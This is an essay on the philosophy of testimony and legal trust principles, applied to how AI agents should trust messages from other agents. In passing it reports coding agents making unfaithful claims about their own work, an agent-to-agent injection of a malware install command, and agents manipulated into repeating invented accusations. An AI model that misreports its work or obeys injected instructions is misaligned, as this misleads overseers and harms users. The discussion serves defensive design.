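Philosophers use *testimony* for any statement that a speaker seriously offers as true. In *The Philosophy of Reid*, a collection that includes his *Inquiry* of 1764, Thomas Reid described two complementary instincts, one to tell the truth unless something tempts us to lie, and the other to believe what others tell us. He thought even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. He argued that if people believed nothing until they had examined it, most of them couldn't find reasons to believe a thousandth of what they hear, and children couldn't learn at all. He also argued that trust doesn't come from experience, because it would then grow with age, and children are the most trusting of all.

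An instinct to believe might still be a bad one to follow. In 1993 the philosopher Tyler Burge proposed an *acceptance principle*, which entitles a hearer to accept an intelligible statement that someone presents as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Burge thinks she doesn't first have to prove that the speaker is reliable, just as someone who sees a red book on a table doesn't first have to prove that her eyes work. According to Herbert's *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* (2025), his reason is that such a statement can be presumed to have a rational source. This argument is meant to work without evidence from experience, and Graham's *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2018) raises three doubts about it.

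Tony Coady defended trust in 1992 with an argument about language. If people said "it's raining" as often on dry days as on wet ones, nobody could learn what the words meant, so a shared language needs most reports to be true. The argument is weaker for machine messages, because a written standard can fix what a code means. The AIS status "under way sailing" keeps its meaning even though nearly every tanker that sends it does so in error.

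Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, describes a general right to trust as a charter for the gullible. False statements are common, so the mere fact that someone said something is a poor reason to believe it. Defenders of trust reply that a hearer loses the right when she has evidence against the speaker. Fricker asks whether the hearer has to look out for such evidence. If she does, she is already assessing the speaker, which is what Fricker wants. If she doesn't, she can keep her right to believe by paying no attention.

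Burge seems to accept the second answer, since on Herbert's reading only reasons available to the hearer count against a statement. CF Crystal's chief officer had a radar that could have contradicted Sanchi's broadcast, but he hadn't looked at the tanker's echo. On Herbert's reading, he may have been entitled to believe the broadcast, although steering by it alone would have breached his duty of lookout. Burge could fairly reply that his principle is about belief, and that an officer needs more than a permissible belief before he risks a collision. But the principle is then much less useful to an agent deciding how to act.

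### The case for wanting grounds

Hume argues in *Of Miracles* (1748) that people have reason to believe witnesses only because experience has shown that memory is fairly good, that most people are inclined to tell the truth, and that they feel ashamed when caught in a lie. He concludes that trust should vary with the evidence. A hearer should be more careful when witnesses are few, contradict each other, have an interest in the matter, or speak hesitantly or too forcefully. An unusual claim also needs better support than an ordinary one.

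Nobody has personally checked enough statements to establish that testimony is generally reliable. Most of what a person knows about the world, including how often witnesses turn out to be right, came from other people. Fricker agrees that a proof that doesn't itself rely on testimony is hopeless, but thinks a hearer doesn't need one. The hearer only needs to know that this speaker is sincere about this statement and competent on its subject. In the same way, an autonomous ship can check one vessel's reported position by radar without first proving that AIS is reliable in general.

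Fricker thinks hearers should stay alert to signs of dishonesty or error, which people mostly do without thinking about it, but needn't investigate everyone they meet. While staying alert, a hearer may presume that a speaker is sincere. The hearer may also presume that the speaker is competent on simple matters, such as the speaker's own name, what the speaker had for breakfast, or a familiar object nearby, because people are nearly always right about these. On harder subjects, the hearer needs to know something about the speaker's abilities.

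That fact doesn't carry over well to software. A coding agent's closest equivalent to what a person ate for breakfast is the work it has just done, and in Yang and colleagues' sample 37% of agents' reports on that work contained an unfaithful claim. The rate per claim must be lower, since each report contains several. If each contained ten and the errors were independent, the rate would be about 4.5% per claim. At Reid's rate of one lie per hundred truths, only about 10% of such reports would contain a false claim. On these assumptions, the coding agents made unfaithful claims several times as often as his great liars lied, though many of those claims overstated the evidence and weren't lies.

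Herbert objects that monitoring adds little when most speakers are honest. If 90 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, someone who picks one without looking will usually get a red one. People are also poor at spotting lies. A review of 384 samples found detection rates within a few points of the 50% expected from guessing, and Herbert cites 57% as a charitable estimate.

Suppose 90% of statements are true, and a hearer correctly judges 57% of the true ones and 57% of the false ones. If she believes only the statements that seem true to her, about 92% of what she believes will be true, compared with 90% if she believes everything. But she will also reject 43% of the true statements.

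But the high rate of honesty Herbert relies on comes from social pressure. Liars may feel guilty, lose their reputation or find that others stop helping them. He accepts that a way of forming beliefs can be reliable in one environment but not in another, so his argument supports unmonitored trust only among speakers who face similar pressures. The studies he cites also tested whether people could judge honesty from a stranger's manner, so their results may not apply to a receiver that reruns a test or measures a range by radar.

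### Vigilance without distrust

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that trust needs constant low-level checking to survive, and that vigilance is the opposite only of *blind* trust. It gives the example of a crowded street, where people walk close to strangers without fear but still watch where others are going, and pay more attention when someone seems careless or aggressive. Speakers and hearers rarely want exactly the same thing, so hearers who never checked would sooner or later lose more from communication than they gained.

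They also question evidence that people automatically believe what they hear. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed volunteers sentences about invented words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. Volunteers who were distracted when that word appeared tended to remember false sentences as true. But it doesn't matter to anyone if a statement about a Monishna is false. In 2005, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with sentences whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic belief disappeared.

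One weakness of the street comparison is that a pedestrian can see where other people are walking, while a false message may look exactly like a true one. The poor results on lie detection make this weakness more serious. A defender of vigilance can reply that hearers have other checks, such as comparing a statement with what they already know or with the speaker's record. Herbert concedes that the lie-detection studies didn't test comparison with what the hearer already knows.

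Sperber and colleagues suggest that the mind may work out what a message would mean if it were true while a separate process judges whether to trust it. Software can do the same, as when a warehouse agent packs an order while it checks the payment with the bank. But an engineer has to build the second process and decide what triggers closer checking. People may have evolved this ability, but a language model does not necessarily have it.

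### What a deceived party may rely on

In 1881 the English Court of Appeal decided *Redgrave v Hurd*, a dispute about a statement that the buyer could easily have checked. Redgrave, a solicitor, wanted a partner who would also buy his house. He told Hurd that his practice earned about £300 a year, when it earned about £200. He showed Hurd summaries showing about £200 a year and said that other papers accounted for the rest. Hurd didn't examine those papers, which showed almost no business. When Hurd found out, he refused to complete the purchase, and Redgrave sued him.

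The court let Hurd cancel the contract. Sir George Jessel, the senior judge, held that someone who makes a false statement can't escape the consequences by arguing that the other side should have investigated. Hurd didn't have to prove that Redgrave knew the figure was wrong.

American law takes a similar line on fraud, according to the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary by the American Law Institute. Under section 540, the victim of a fraudulent statement may rely on it even if an investigation would have exposed it. Under section 541, he may not rely on it if he knows it is false or its falsity is obvious to him. A buyer who looks at a one-eyed horse, for example, can't complain that the seller called it sound. Section 552A is stricter on the victim when the speaker was merely careless, because a victim who was also careless in relying on the statement can't recover his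 loss.

Without section 540, a fraudster could keep his profits by choosing trusting victims, even though he could have prevented their loss by telling the truth. That is a reason to keep these rules, even though they might seem to reward people who don't check.

The law of fraud is a weak argument for programming an agent to trust, because a deceiver can be liable even to a victim who should not have relied on the statement. Suppose a warehouse agent releases a customer's goods because a thief's agent has sent "payment approved". The thief is liable to the warehouse even if one call to the bank would have exposed the lie. But the warehouse may still be liable to the customer for failing to make that call, and its claim against the thief is worth nothing if nobody can find him.

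Section 541 is also hard to apply to software. A person glancing at a screen might miss that a "moored" ship is reporting 102 knots, but a program can compare the two fields in less than a millisecond. If "obvious" means whatever a cursory look would reveal, much more is obvious to a program than to a person. A court could reasonably conclude, for instance, that an agent had no right to rely on a message with an invalid signature, even if the agent never checked the signature.

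### The principle of trust in traffic

German courts developed a principle of traffic law called the *Vertrauensgrundsatz*, or principle of trust. A driver who obeys the rules may assume that other road users will do the same, until there are signs that they won't. A driver on a priority road therefore doesn't have to slow down for every car waiting at a side street. If he did, traffic would crawl, and his braking could endanger the car behind.

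The principle has several exceptions.

| Situation | Why the driver can't rely on the rules |
|---|---|
| A car approaches the give-way line much too fast | Its movement suggests that it won't stop |
| Children, elderly people or people who visibly need help are near the road | German traffic regulations require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake for them |
| Many road users commonly break a particular rule | A careful driver expects it |
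| The driver is breaking a relevant rule himself | He can't usually demand that others make up for his own breach |

Driver licensing, number plates and insurance don't fully explain why the principle works, because it also covers adult pedestrians and cyclists, who have no licence or number plate. They still have a strong reason to obey the rules, because they may be hurt if they don't. A software agent that sends a false message usually risks nothing comparable, although its operator might.

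The principle also protects those who trust others to follow the rules more than those who trust what others say they will do. Under the German decisions on turn signals, a driver may expect another car to stop where the law requires it to, but needs more than a flashing indicator before relying on it to turn.

Here too, permission to rely doesn't always rule out liability. The principle helps decide whether the trusting driver was at fault. Even if he wasn't, the keeper of his car may have to pay for part of the damage, because German law makes keepers liable for the general danger of running a car.

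### Zero trust

Security engineers have moved in the opposite direction. Companies used to guard the edge of their network and let the machines inside communicate fairly freely, so an attacker who took over one machine could often reach many others. *Zero trust* designs remove that advantage. In *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020), the US standards agency NIST describes one in which a machine gets no access merely because it is on the company's network or because the company owns it, and logging in to one service doesn't automatically give access to another.

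Each time a person or program requests access, a *policy engine* determines whether to allow it. The decision can depend on who is asking, the condition of their device, what they want and whether the request is unusual. A separate enforcement point then opens or blocks the connection. The permission covers one session and should include only what the task requires.

In an experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, one agent passed another a command to install malicious software. An enforcement point that stopped the second agent from installing software would have blocked the attack, whether or not that agent trusted the message.

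Zero trust controls access but doesn't establish whether an agent's claims are true. A coding agent may be fully authorised to report test results and still report them falsely. Defenders of zero trust can reply that tight permissions limit the damage a false report can do. But zero trust still depends on a trustworthy policy engine, which decides whether to grant access, and on the accuracy of the information that engine uses. NIST warns that an attacker who subverts the engine could approve harmful requests, and that an attack that makes it unreachable could halt work across the company.

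### Testing the defaults on AI agents

Much of the case for trusting people depends on pressures that software agents may not face.

| What supports trust between people | What replaces it for software agents |
|---|---|
| Shame at being caught in a lie (Hume) | The operator may feel it, but may never see the message |
| An instinct to tell the truth unless tempted (Reid) | Training, which produces different rates of false reports in different models and tasks |
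| A manner that gives liars away (Fricker) | Often nothing, because a false report can be as fluent as a true one |
| Loss of reputation and help (Herbert) | The same loss, unless the agent can return under a new name |
| Risk of being hurt in a collision | A deposit or a fine, if anyone can enforce it |

New names can be very cheap. At the lowest median cost Xiong and colleagues found, $10 would pay for faking or destroying about 3,700 reputations. Suppose a shop earns €5 from an honest stranger's order and loses €100 to a dishonest one. If 980 of 1,000 orders are honest, the shop earns €4,900 and loses €2,000, so trusting everyone is profitable. But if cheats notice this and send 30 more orders under new names, the shop's losses rise to €5,000, more than it earns. The default therefore affects who turns up, so last year's strangers being mostly honest is weak evidence that next year's will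 be.

The researchers Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that when people can change their names freely, a group can still cooperate widely if newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have built a record. In their model, no other stable arrangement did much better. This supports doubting new agents, but it means that honest newcomers are treated worse too.

An agent with a long record of honesty can still be under someone else's influence. On Microsoft's internal platform, attackers got agents to repeat invented accusations in their own words. Fricker's test of sincerity is little use here, because an agent may show no sign of deceit while passing on an attacker's claim. NIST warned of part of this problem in 2020, when it said attackers might trick software agents into doing things the attackers weren't allowed to do themselves.

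Because of weaknesses like these, Hu and Rong, who classified the grounds for trust between agents, recommend designs that are "trustless by default". Such designs require proofs and deposits before actions that could do serious harm, and use reputation only as a supplement. This is sensible for payments and changes to important systems, but it depends heavily on mechanisms that are still slow, costly or missing.

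Reid thought people would be unable to examine most of what they hear, but a connected car can check 500 signed messages a second. Software can therefore often quickly check who sent a message. Checking whether the message is true can be much harder, because rerunning a large set of tests takes time and some facts leave no evidence outside the sender. So the two checks need different defaults. An agent can refuse every unsigned message with almost no delay, but it would have to give up much of its work if it also refused every message it hadn't verified.

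### What universal doubt costs

The time spent on checks adds up when agents exchange many messages. If a job involves 200 messages and each check takes 2 seconds, checking them one after another adds almost seven minutes. When Mao and colleagues made orchestrators check before acting, the average time per task under one harness more than doubled. If agents had to check everything, an attacker could exploit that by sending thousands of claims that are easy to make and slow to check.

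An agent also can't check every declaration, because checking one often means relying on another. If it asks a bank whether a payment went through, the bank's answer is itself a declaration, and an auditor who confirms that answer would need checking too. Reid made a similar point about promises, which can't prove a speaker's honesty because the hearer must already trust the speaker's word. Direct measurements such as a radar echo can settle some questions, but many facts about payments, permissions and contracts exist only in someone's records, so the agent eventually has to accept a source without further checks.

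Doubting by default also shuts out honest agents that can't prove their claims. A large company can pay for audits, certificates and deposits, while a student or a small charity running one agent may not be able to. The proposed US drone rule would have a similar effect on pilots, since in most places an aircraft without a transmitter would lose its right of way however carefully its pilot flew. If every receiver demands a credential, whoever issues the credentials can also decide who may take part.

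Finally, a check can expose private information. A coding agent might have to reveal its command log to prove that it ran its tests, and the log could contain passwords or a client's code. NIST warns that the records a zero-trust system collects about users and devices are a target for attackers. A warehouse that confirms every payment with a bank also tells the bank which customers it serves and when. The warehouse can reveal less by sending only a payment number and asking for a yes or no, but the bank can still look up who made the payment.
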